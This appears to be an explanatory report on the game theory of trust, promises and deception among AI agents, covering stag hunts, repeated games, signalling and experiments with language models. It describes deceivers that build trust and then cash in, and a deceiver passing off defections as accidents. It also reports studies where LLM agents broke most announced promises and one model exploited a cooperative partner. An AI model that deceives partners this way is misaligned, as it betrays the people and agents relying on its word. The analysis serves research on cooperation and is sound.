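Agents that cooperate no matter what they expect can also halt the spread. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, solve a version with such agents. If they make up a share u of the population and the tolerances of the rest range evenly from 0 to 100%, the share that defects is:

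q / (q + u)

With 5% deceivers and 20% unconditional cooperators, defection stops spreading at 20% of agents, but with 5% of each, it stops at half. Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, but they give the more trusting agents a reason to cooperate, which reassures others. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describe this as a benign spiral working against the vicious one. They also consider players with correlated types, which similar AI agents would probably have. A player close to defecting then thinks its opponent is more likely to be a committed defector, which makes the fear worse.

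### How talk can stop the spread

Aumann's objection to promises applies to the arms race too, but Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk helps. Each country first says "Dove" or "Hawk", which doesn't directly affect payoffs. Countries with the lowest costs of arming ("very tough") and the highest ("normal") say "Dove", while those in between ("fairly tough") say "Hawk".

| Messages | What the countries do |
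|---|---|
| Both say "Dove" | Normal countries stay unarmed, very tough ones arm |
| One says "Dove", the other "Hawk" | Both arm |
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither arms |

The deceivers are the very tough countries, which say "Dove" because that gives them the best chance of arming against an unarmed opponent. Normal countries say "Dove" because they want peace and can bear some risk. Fairly tough countries would cooperate with a partner they were sure of, but they find trusting a "Dove" too risky. They say "Hawk" instead, which gives up peace with most partners but lets them know exactly what the other side will do.

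This blocks the spread of doubt because the nervous countries identify themselves. With the numbers above, one solution of the paper's equations has 19% of countries very tough, 17% fairly tough and 64% normal. A normal country that hears "Dove" faces a 23% risk that the other country will arm, and the least tolerant normal country would accept a risk of up to 26%. Neither country arms in 44% of pairs, whereas every country would arm without talk.

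Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of peace approaches 100% as μ, and with it the share of committed aggressors, approaches zero. In this example, the chance rises slowly. Both countries stay unarmed in about 65% of pairs when 1% of countries are committed aggressors, and in about 86% when 0.1% are. Talk also leads some countries to deceive. In the original example, only 5% of countries would arm against a partner certain to stay unarmed, but 19% say "Dove" and then arm.

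### Doubt about the game itself

Two agents can also fail to cooperate when neither doubts the other's character. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) studies countries that are unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game they are in depends only on the balance between offensive and defensive weapons. Each country gets its own reading of that balance, which may be slightly wrong, and a high reading indicates a stag hunt.

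Suppose each country cooperated whenever its reading was above some cut-off. A country with a reading right at the cut-off would think the other's reading was equally likely to be higher or lower, so it would put the chance that the other cooperates at about 1/2. With Aumann's payoffs, that chance must be at least 7/8 for cooperation to be worthwhile, so the country would defect. Countries with slightly higher readings would defect too, and the same argument then applies to the new, higher cut-off. No cut-off is high enough to sustain cooperation, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, even when both countries are certain that they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain too.

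This result depends on a very long chain of beliefs about beliefs, which few real agents would follow to the end. Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deeper suspicions. The result also depends on the payoffs. Cooperation could survive if a country needed less than 50% confidence in its partner to cooperate.

Talk doesn't restore cooperation in the cases Acharya and Ramsay solved. It fails if only one country can speak and has a finite list of messages, or if both can speak but each has only two messages, provided that cooperating with a cooperator is only slightly better than defecting against one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, countries have different private costs, so the nervous ones have their own reason to say "Hawk". In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the doubt concerns a fact that affects both countries in the same way, and countries with low readings of it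 gain by sending the same message as those with high readings. Acharya and Ramsay leave open whether a richer conversation would help.

A message about intentions may settle an AI agent's doubt about another agent's aims but leave it unsure how that agent understands the rules of the marketplace. Two agents that trust each other's aims could still defect because of this uncertainty about each other.

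### Misread actions

A mistake can make an honest agent look like a deceiver. In *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), members of two groups take turns acting. Each member sees only how the previous member of the other group seemed to treat it, then decides how to treat that member and the next one. Each group is made up entirely of honest types or entirely of bad types that always defect. Observers sometimes mistake cooperation for defection.

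Suppose the chance that the other group is bad is 5%, the chance of a mistake is 1%, and the payoffs are those of the stag hunt. The first agent to see an apparent defection should conclude that the other group is bad with probability:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%

It therefore defects, the next agent sees a real defection, and the distrust continues. But as time passes, an apparent defection becomes weaker evidence. After t encounters, there have been t chances for a mistake to start the conflict, so the probability that the other group is bad is:

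0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ))

With these numbers, doubt about the other group's honesty falls below about 21%, the highest level at which an agent will risk cooperating, after 22 encounters. The next agent then cooperates whatever it has seen. If both groups are honest, trust returns and lasts until someone makes another mistake.

Making mistakes rarer helps only partly, because conflicts start less often but last longer. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1%, conflicts start about a tenth as often, but an apparent defection is such strong evidence of bad intentions that agents try cooperation again only every 205 encounters. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that the losses don't vanish as mistakes become rare, unless the initial doubt about the other group vanishes too. An earlier version of their paper, *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), applies the same mechanism to breakdowns of trade and communication.

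Agents in this model break out of the conflict because they can't remember how it began. In their 2023 chapter, Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare them with agents that remember everything. Honest agents of this second kind eventually learn to trust each other if both sides can see when one has misread the other. But if only the side that misread an action knows what it saw, a few early mistakes can trap two honest sides in permanent conflict.

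### Why deceivers persist

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 3, if honest agents believe promises and cooperate, they average 3(1 − q) and deceivers average 3(1 − q) + 1. A deceiver averages 2.5 when half the population is honest and 3.7 when 90% is, because it more often meets an agent that believes its promise. If developers copy whichever agents earn the most, deceivers will multiply until their share q passes 2/3 and honest agents give up on cooperation.

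In the stag hunt, by contrast, honest hunters average 8.55 and deceivers 7.95 when q = 5%, so a deceiver would do better to become honest. Deceivers have an advantage only when q is above 1/8. A small group of deceivers will last only if their payoffs are different, like those of the countries that always want to arm, or if nobody corrects them.

Honest agents might use a signal to find each other. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) imagined a few mutants with a "secret handshake" appearing in a population stuck in a bad equilibrium. The mutants cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and treat everyone else as the rest of the population does. In the stag hunt, they get 9 with each other and 7 with the others, so they spread. An impostor that gave the handshake and then hunted rabbits would get 8 with them instead of 9, so the better outcome lasts.

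Mutants also spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they get 3 with each other while everyone else gets 1. But here an impostor gets 4. As impostors multiply, the signal stops identifying cooperators, and Robson concluded that players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can reach the better outcome only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* extends the idea to handshakes that lower the giver's payoff. If the handshake lowers it by 0.1 in the example game, mutants outperform ordinary defectors only once they make up more than 5% of the population.

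Dishonest agents may send a reassuring message even if they must give up some of their payoff to do so. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), an agent can make this sacrifice to reassure its partner before a stag hunt. If the sacrifice is too small, bad types send the message so often that it no longer reassures the partner, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. In between, bad types send it just often enough to leave the partner undecided. With Aumann's payoffs, the message makes the partner 7/8 sure that the sender is honest. If 30% of potential senders are bad, for example, they send it a third as often as honest ones do. Bad types send the message because it works, but it still prevents some conflicts.

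Some signals are hard to fake. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that a person who blushes when lying will sometimes suffer for it, but can gain a great deal if others know about the blush, because they can trust that person. However, if looking for the blush takes effort, people have little reason to look when nearly everyone is honest, so Frank's argument leads to a population that mixes honest and dishonest people rather than a wholly honest one.

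In the example game, suppose an honest agent can give up 0.1 of its payoff to find out for certain whether its partner is a deceiver, and then defects if it is. The partner is a deceiver with probability q, and in that case checking gets the honest agent 1 instead of 0, so checking is worthwhile only when q is above 10%. Below that, honest agents stop checking and deceivers earn more than honest agents. Above it, honest agents check, deceivers get only 1, and their numbers fall. The population can settle at 10% deceivers, with 37% of honest agents checking their partners. Both types then average 2.7. Halving the payoff lost by checking would halve the share of deceivers, but eliminating them would require checks that don't reduce the payoff at all.

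Deceivers may also invest more in escaping detection. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* cites a later argument by Frank that scrutiny should increase with the harm that cheats do. It adds that manipulation should increase with the gains from cheating, which could lead to an arms race that neither side wins.

Honesty may also be a matter of degree. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2017) model partners who promise each other effort on a joint project and may suffer a psychological cost, like k in earlier sections, if they break the promise. They found that evolution strongly tends to favour intermediate costs, which leave agents neither fully honest nor indifferent to their word.

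### Trusting wrongly and suspecting wrongly

The limits on q come from weighing two mistakes. An agent can trust a deceiver, or it can suspect an honest partner. The highest q at which trust is worthwhile is:

cost of suspecting wrongly / (cost of suspecting wrongly + cost of trusting wrongly)

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma with conditional promises, G = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trusting a deceiver | 7 | 1 |
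| Cost of suspecting an honest partner | 1 | 2 |
| Highest q | 1/8 | 2/3 |

Cooperation survives much less doubt in the stag hunt, even though it is an equilibrium there without any help, because a hunter loses far more by wrongly trusting a partner than by wrongly suspecting one.

These are only the agent's own losses. A hunter who wrongly suspects an honest partner loses 1, but the partner, left alone with the stag, loses 9. Individual caution can therefore leave honest agents worse off as a group. At q = 15%, they would average 7.65 if they all hunted stag and 7 if they all hunted rabbits. But each would do better by hunting rabbits while the others hunted stag, so they all hunt rabbits and get 7. A developer that runs many honest agents could instruct them all to keep cooperating until q reaches 2/9, when the group no longer gains from it.

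In a trade, a lower price can make up for some of the doubt. The folding bike from earlier is worth $50 to the seller and $90 to the buyer if it is sound, but suppose it would be worth only $20 to the buyer with a cracked frame. At $65, the buyer gains $25 if the seller's agent is honest about the frame and loses $45 if it isn't, so the buyer can accept a risk of up to 36%. At $55, the limit rises to 50%, and at $50, the lowest price the seller of a sound bike will take, it is 57%. If buyers think the risk is any higher, an honest seller can't sell the bike.

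## How does repeated interaction change what a deceptive agent does?

An agent that breaks its promise in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 and faces no later consequences. If the same two agents are likely to meet again, the partner can respond, and cheating may no longer benefit the agent.

The simplest response is a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose the partner uses one. After each round, another follows with probability δ, so at δ = 0.9 the agents can expect ten rounds in total. The agent's expected payoffs are:

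- from always cooperating: G + δG + δ²G + … = G/(1 − δ)
- from always defecting: (G + 1) + δ + δ² + … = G + 1 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when:

**Gδ ≥ 1**

So δ must be at least 1/G, or 1/3 when G = 3. Defecting later doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round.

This condition is the similarity condition Gb ≥ 1 with δ in place of b. In both cases, the agent gives up 1 by cooperating and receives G if its partner also cooperates. A similar partner cooperates in the same round with probability b, while a partner with a trigger strategy responds by cooperating in the next round, which happens with probability δ. In the repeated game, though, the partner sees the agent's choice and reacts to it, so causal and evidential reasoners agree on when to cooperate.

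Similarity and repetition together can sustain cooperation when neither would alone. An evidential reasoner whose partner is similar and may return keeps cooperating if G(b + δ − bδ) ≥ 1, where the expression in brackets is the chance that the partner reciprocates now or later. With G = 3 and b = δ = 0.2, the left side is 1.08, but with only similarity or only repetition it would be 0.6.

### The folk theorem

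Trigger strategies can support much more than steady cooperation. Under the folk theorem for repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than its minimax payoff. Early versions relied on threats that the punisher might not want to carry out. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a two-player version with credible threats. After a defection, both players hold each other to the minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, restarting the punishment if either departs from it, and then return to the agreed plan.

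The theorem allows too many equilibria. With G = 3, one agent could cooperate in every round while the other cooperates in every second round. They would average 1.5 and 3.5, which sufficiently patient agents could sustain because both get more than their minimax payoff of 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, since neither gains by cooperating with a partner that will always defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* notes that people who play only a few such games often fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and some try to cooperate while others defect.

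The table shows the total payoffs from choosing a strategy for the whole relationship, with G = 3 and δ = 0.9.

| | Partner uses a trigger strategy | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a trigger strategy | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| Agent always defects | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. A promise to cooperate is now self-committing even without a penalty for lying, because an agent whose partner believes the promise gets 30 by keeping it and 13 by breaking it. The promise still isn't self-signalling. An agent that plans to defect will also make it, because that agent gets 13 if its partner believes the promise and 10 if its partner doesn't.

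### A deceiver can cheat only once

Suppose a share q of partners are deceivers that always defect, and the rest use the trigger strategy. An honest agent has to decide whether to cooperate in the first round.

If the partner is a deceiver, opening with cooperation costs the agent 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and defects from then on. If the partner is honest, the agent gains the difference between the two sums above, which is (Gδ − 1)/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if:

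(1 − q) × (Gδ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ q

Solving for q gives the highest tolerable share of deceivers:

**q ≤ (Gδ − 1)/(Gδ − δ)**

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | 0 | 89% | 99% |
| G = 3 | 50% | 94% | 99.5% |
| G = 10 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

With G = 3 and δ = 0.9, the agent risks losing 1 for a chance to gain 17, so it should cooperate in the first round even if only one partner in 18 is honest. In the stag hunt, the same calculation at δ = 0.9 raises the limit from 12.5% to 73%.

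Deceivers also lose their advantage over honest agents. In the one-shot game, they always earned 1 more. In the repeated game with 10% deceivers, an honest agent averages 27.9 per relationship and a deceiver 12.7, so developers who copied the most successful agents would copy the honest ones. This result assumes that a deceiver can't leave after cheating and find a new partner who doesn't know about it.

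It also assumes that deceivers are rather stupid. A deceiver that understood the table would cooperate for as long as it benefited from doing so, and during that time its partner couldn't tell it from an honest agent.

### How a little doubt can produce cooperation

Suppose two selfish agents know there will be exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. What they do in round 99 can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1.

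People usually cooperate for a while even when they know how many rounds there will be. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players might do the same if one of them has a small doubt about whether the other is selfish.

In their model, agents A and B are both selfish, but B thinks there is a probability p that A can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. With the payoffs for G = 3, the argument goes like this:

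1. If it ever became common knowledge that A is selfish, both agents would defect in all the remaining rounds and get 1 each time.
2. A tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner that has just cooperated. If A does so, it gives itself away. It gets at most 4 in that round, which is 3 more than under mutual defection, and 1 in every round after that.
3. B can cooperate until A defects and then defect for good. This costs B at most 1 if A is selfish, and gains it 2 per round if A really plays tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, B can therefore expect at least 2pn − 1 more than under mutual defection.
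4. By imitating a tit-for-tat player, A gets nearly as much as B does. Allowing for the worst that could happen along the way, A's expected gain over mutual defection is at least 2p(n − 2) − 7.
5. A therefore keeps up the imitation whenever 2p(n − 2) − 7 is greater than 3, which means whenever n is greater than 2 + 5/p.

In every equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p, the chance that A is sincere, but not on the length of the game. At p = 10%, the limit is roughly 170 rounds. The agents do better in equilibria where no other equilibrium would be better for both of them. In those equilibria, nobody defects while more than 3 + 5/p rounds remain, which is 53 rounds at p = 10% and 503 at p = 1%. So in those equilibria of a 1,000-round game, a 1% chance that A is sincere is enough to make two selfish agents cooperate for at least the first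 497 rounds.

These limits are loose. Even at p = 100%, the formula allows defection in the last eight rounds, but an agent that knew it was facing a tit-for-tat player would defect only in the last round.

A selfish A and a sincere one behave identically until near the end, so after hundreds of honest rounds B still puts the chance that A is sincere at p. But B can rely on A until then, because A would lose too much by deceiving B.

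The agents can cooperate even if B isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which A is selfish and B knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A plays tit-for-tat to try to deceive B, and B acts as if deceived because it profits from A's cooperation. With further layers of uncertainty about who knows what, the agents still cooperate until near the end, as long as A's selfishness is not common knowledge.

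The effect depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose the doubt is instead about whether a partner may enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to cheating. If only one agent might have this preference, both defect throughout. If both might have it, cooperation becomes possible but not certain, for the same reason as in any stag hunt.

Fudenberg and Maskin extended this idea with a construction in which each agent has a small probability e of being a "crazy" type that cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. A selfish agent with n rounds left gets at most n + 3 if it defects. If it cooperates, it gets 3n when its partner is crazy and at least n − 1 otherwise. At e = 10%, cooperating is better whenever at least 20 rounds remain.

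But Fudenberg and Maskin could replace this crazy type with others, such as one that insists on the lopsided bargain of 1.5 and 3.5. By choosing the right type, they could support approximately any outcome that the folk theorem allows, however small e is. A little doubt therefore helps cooperation only if the agent suspects that its partner rewards cooperation, not that its partner always defects.

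### Tests of the 1982 model

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by changing what people believed about their partners. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the design. Everyone made 200 choices, under one of four conditions:

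- "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner within each game.
- "Computer50" was the same, except that each partner had a 50% chance of being a program that played tit-for-tat.
- "Computer0" lowered that chance to 0.1%.
- "Strangers" played 200 one-shot games.

As the model predicts, people cooperated most in Computer50 and least among Strangers. By the end of the session, over 60% of people in the three repeated conditions cooperated in the first round of a game, and fewer than 10% did in the last round. The Partners and Computer50 groups also learned to cooperate for longer. At first, a pair's earliest defection came before round 2 on average, but by the last game it came after round 5.

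Some strangers kept cooperating even though they had no reputation to protect. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of people are altruistic. If so, it is reasonable to bet on meeting a sincere partner, and selfish players have someone to imitate.

Other experiments fit the model less well. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, from about round 9 of 10 to about round 7. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, the first player could see how the second had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed the doubt that the model depends on, but cooperation increased.

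The longest experiment that Embrey and colleagues describe, by Mao and colleagues, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in each game, but then this shift mostly stopped. Embrey and colleagues attribute the stabilization to the roughly 40% of players who never defected first, even though this considerably lowered their payoffs. A share that large supports cooperation much more strongly than the 1% of sincere cooperators in the example above, but a population of AI agents may not contain a similar share.

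### When a deceiver cashes in

A selfish agent that has been honest so far can still gain by cheating when the stakes are unusually high. With G = 3 and δ = 0.9, an agent that loses a cooperative partner loses 2 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, or 18 in total. Cheating gains it only 1 at ordinary stakes. But if the payoffs in one round are 20 times as large as usual, cheating in that round gains it 20, which is more than the 18 it loses.

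In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People in his models become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend until it can gain more by exploiting that trust than by keeping it.

In a two-round example of the trade-off, an adviser tells an agent which of two suppliers to use. The agent wins the stakes if it picks the better supplier, loses them if it picks the worse one, and breaks even on average if it ignores the advice and guesses. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the agent loses. The stakes are 1 in the first round and 10 in the second.

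An enemy that lies immediately gains 1, but the agent then stops listening. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1, then gains 10 by lying, for a total of 9. In general, an enemy tells the truth first when the second stakes are more than twice the first. If the agent initially thought the adviser was more likely a friend than an enemy, it follows the advice both times. The good first-round advice is not evidence of friendship, because an enemy would have given it too.

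A more suspicious agent learns something about the adviser from the first round. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy adviser lies in the first round one time in three. True advice then raises the agent's estimate to exactly 50%, and the agent follows the second piece of advice one time in five, which makes the enemy indifferent between lying in the first round and waiting to lie in the second.

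According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the deceiver in such models usually builds trust early and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, the deceiver is a known adversary, a spy who may have a secret source of information. The spy holds off using what it learns so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and act more openly.

An AI agent's honesty when the stakes are low is weak evidence that it will be honest when they are high. A purchasing agent that has described a hundred $50 items honestly may never have had enough to gain from lying.

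### Starting small

One defence is to limit the harm from early cheating and make it hard for a deceiver to wait for a later chance. Suppose the first round has a tenth of the normal stakes and all later rounds have full stakes. If deceivers always defect, an honest agent with G = 3 and δ = 0.9 can tolerate a share of deceivers, q, of 99.4% instead of 94%, because it loses only 0.1 to a deceiver. If the first round is small enough, the agent can tolerate any share of such deceivers short of 100%.

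A more patient deceiver might cooperate in the small round and cheat in the first large one. Whether it does depends on how fast the stakes grow. Take a deceiver that gives the next round a weight of only 0.1, perhaps because it expects its operator to replace it soon. Measured against mutual defection, it gains 3 times the stakes by cheating and 2 times the stakes by cooperating:

- If the stakes jump from 0.1 to 1, cheating immediately gains 0.3, while waiting one round gains 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. It waits.
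- If the stakes only triple, from 0.1 to 0.3, waiting gains 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.29. It cheats immediately, while the stakes are still small.

In general, a deceiver that weights the next round by w cheats at once if the stakes grow by a factor of less than 1/(Gw) per round. The less the deceiver cares about the future, the faster an honest agent can raise the stakes without giving it a reason to wait.

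Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models partners who are unsure about each other and set the stakes together. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad types quickly reveal themselves by acting differently. Two good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

But the partners must stick to the schedule. Once a small round has gone well, both may want to move straight to full stakes, and a deceiver who expects that has a reason to wait. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that a strong condition on such renegotiation leaves only one equilibrium, in which the partners still start small. The types separate more slowly in that equilibrium than when the partners can commit to a schedule.

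In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) tested this with people who played the Prisoner's Dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. The players learned to put less in the first round, which helped them cooperate. As in the calculation above, the stakes should be larger in the second round, but not by too much.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

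An honest agent can also defect by accident, because a message arrives late, a payment fails or the agent misreads its instructions. Its partner may mistake this for deceit, as with the misread actions in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

Trigger strategies handle such accidents badly. Suppose each agent that tries to cooperate fails 1% of the time. With G = 3 and δ = 0.9, two agents using the trigger strategy average 26.8 instead of 30, because the first accident ends their cooperation. At δ = 0.99 they average 167 instead of 300. The loss is greater in longer relationships because an accident will almost certainly happen early in them.

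If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back, and they take turns exploiting each other. Their average payoff is then 2 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second accident can leave them both defecting for good, which Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, call a "death spiral".

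Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by still cooperating with probability f after the partner defects. Payne and Alloui-Cros use an f of 10%, so an accidental defection leads to nine rounds of retaliation on average. If f were 1/3, it would lead to two.

Forgiveness also gives a selfish partner less reason to cooperate. A partner that defects gains 1 now and loses G in the next round only if the agent doesn't forgive it. If the agent forgives a fraction f of defections, the partner keeps cooperating if Gδ(1 − f) ≥ 1. With G = 3 and δ = 0.9, the agent can forgive at most 63% of defections before its partner does better by always defecting.

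A partner that defects whatever happens costs a forgiving agent more, because it can cheat the agent again each time the agent forgives it. If honest agents use generous tit-for-tat, the highest share of deceivers they can tolerate falls as they become more forgiving:

| Share of defections forgiven | Expected loss to a deceiver | Highest q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 88% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 67% |

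An agent should forgive defections more readily when accidents are common and less readily when deceivers are common. A deceiver will want its partner to think accidents are common, and will claim its own defections were accidents. Logs or receipts that show what went wrong would let an agent forgive real accidents without forgiving deliberate defections.

### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have mostly tested language models in repeated games without promises, so these experiments show how models respond to a partner's actions but not whether the models keep promises.

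In the best-known study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. It defected in every round when told in advance that the partner would behave this way. But when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3. This is a sensible response to noise, but a deceiver could exploit it by claiming to make occasional mistakes.

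Defecting throughout is the equilibrium in a game of known length, so GPT-4's refusal to forgive wasn't necessarily an error. It also wasn't typical of models from that period. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people do.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With their payoffs, trigger strategies can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2. The models discussed the time horizon in their written reasoning and played differently as it changed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners. OpenAI's stayed cooperative even in hostile populations, where this hurt them badly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the quickest to restore cooperation, including after it had defected successfully. These models are now well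 out of date, so the differences between companies may no longer hold.

Newer models seem to need repetition more to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four games, including the example Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2. All six consistently defected in one-shot games but often cooperated when the same players met repeatedly. Their written reasoning mostly justified this by self-interest. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, cooperation increased, as we would expect if deceivers earn less in repeated play.

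To respond well to its partner, an agent must work out the partner's strategy. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked this process inside a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five simple programs, seeing only the last ten rounds of each game. After every sentence of its reasoning, they measured what it believed about its partner and how likely it was to defect. The model usually settled on a belief first and then on an action.

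In one game against a program that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every round after that. There is no evidence that it planned this from the start, but its partner would have seen the same pattern of good behaviour followed by exploitation that Sobel's theory predicts of a deceiver.

The model did worse against tit-for-tat. In almost half of the rounds, it finished its reasoning with the wrong conclusion about its partner's strategy. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the tit-for-tat player for one that always defects, and it kept defecting in response. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up wrong about this partner, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. It also grew more confident during a game, whether or not it was right.

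Some of this confusion is unavoidable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player and one that always defects have identical records, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see how they respond. In the example game with G = 3 and δ = 0.9, cooperating twice in a row lowers a player's total payoff by 1.9 if the partner always defects and raises it by 17 if the partner plays tit-for-tat. The test is therefore worthwhile if there is even a 10% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent that is sure its partner is a deceiver will never try it, so it won't find out whether the partner was only retaliating.

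Another approach is to take part of the decision away from the model. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat from the moves alone. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) has the language model guess the partner's strategy from the history, giving more weight to recent rounds. A separate procedure then simulates how the game would continue and picks the agent's best strategy against the guessed one. This should help a model that identifies its partner's strategy correctly but responds badly. The procedure can't by itself correct a wrong guess, and a deceiver that has played perfect tit-for-tat so far will still look like a tit-for-tat player.

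## How often do AI agents break the promises they make to each other?

In experiments, language-model agents have broken anywhere from none to nearly all of the promises they made to each other, depending on the game, the model and the partners.

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play a game for ten rounds. Each round had three steps:

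1. Each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it planned to announce.
2. The agents publicly announced their actions one after another, so later speakers had already seen some of the announcements.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

The agents then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings became part of the next round's prompt. Agents did not have to do what they announced, and all were prompted to maximise their own payout. The experiment covered six games and three models, in both uniform and mixed groups, and produced about 126,000 observations, one per agent per round.

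The table shows how often agents acted differently from their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | Rules for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone splits the bill equally, whatever they order | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going to the bar pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
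| Tragedy of the Commons | Each keeps its catch of 0 to 5 fish, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0 and the others get 1, or −5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Each puts 0 to 5 tokens into a pot, which grows by half before all share it equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Each gets three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

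Agents had the least reason to lie in the Weakest Link game. The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that plans to do little gains nothing by persuading the others to do more. In the Diner's Dilemma, every diner wants the others to order cheap meals, whatever it plans to order. The three models broke 13% of their announcements on average in Weakest Link and 74% in the Diner's Dilemma. Incentives explain only part of the variation. GPT and Claude agents both ordered the expensive meal almost every time in the Diner's Dilemma, but GPT's rate of broken announcements was 70 percentage points higher because Claude agents usually announced truthfully that they would order it.

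### How honesty changes over ten rounds

The averages do not show that nearly all the agents broke their word in the first round, when they had never met their partners. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 90% of GPT agents and all Claude agents promised a cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. In the first round of Public Goods, 97% of GPT agents and all Claude agents broke their word and contributed almost nothing. These first-round rates are more relevant than the averages for agents that meet only once.

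Over the following rounds, Shi and colleagues saw four patterns:

- **Constant lying.** GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. Llama's rates, also high, varied even less in El Farol and Public Goods.
- **A quick switch to honesty.** Claude's rate in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% to 6% in the second round and then stayed between 12% and 28%. In Public Goods, GPT's rate fell from 97% to 5% by the last round.
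- **A slow decline.** Claude's rate in the Tragedy of the Commons fell from 95% to 41%, and Llama's in the Weakest Link game fell from 72% to 10%.
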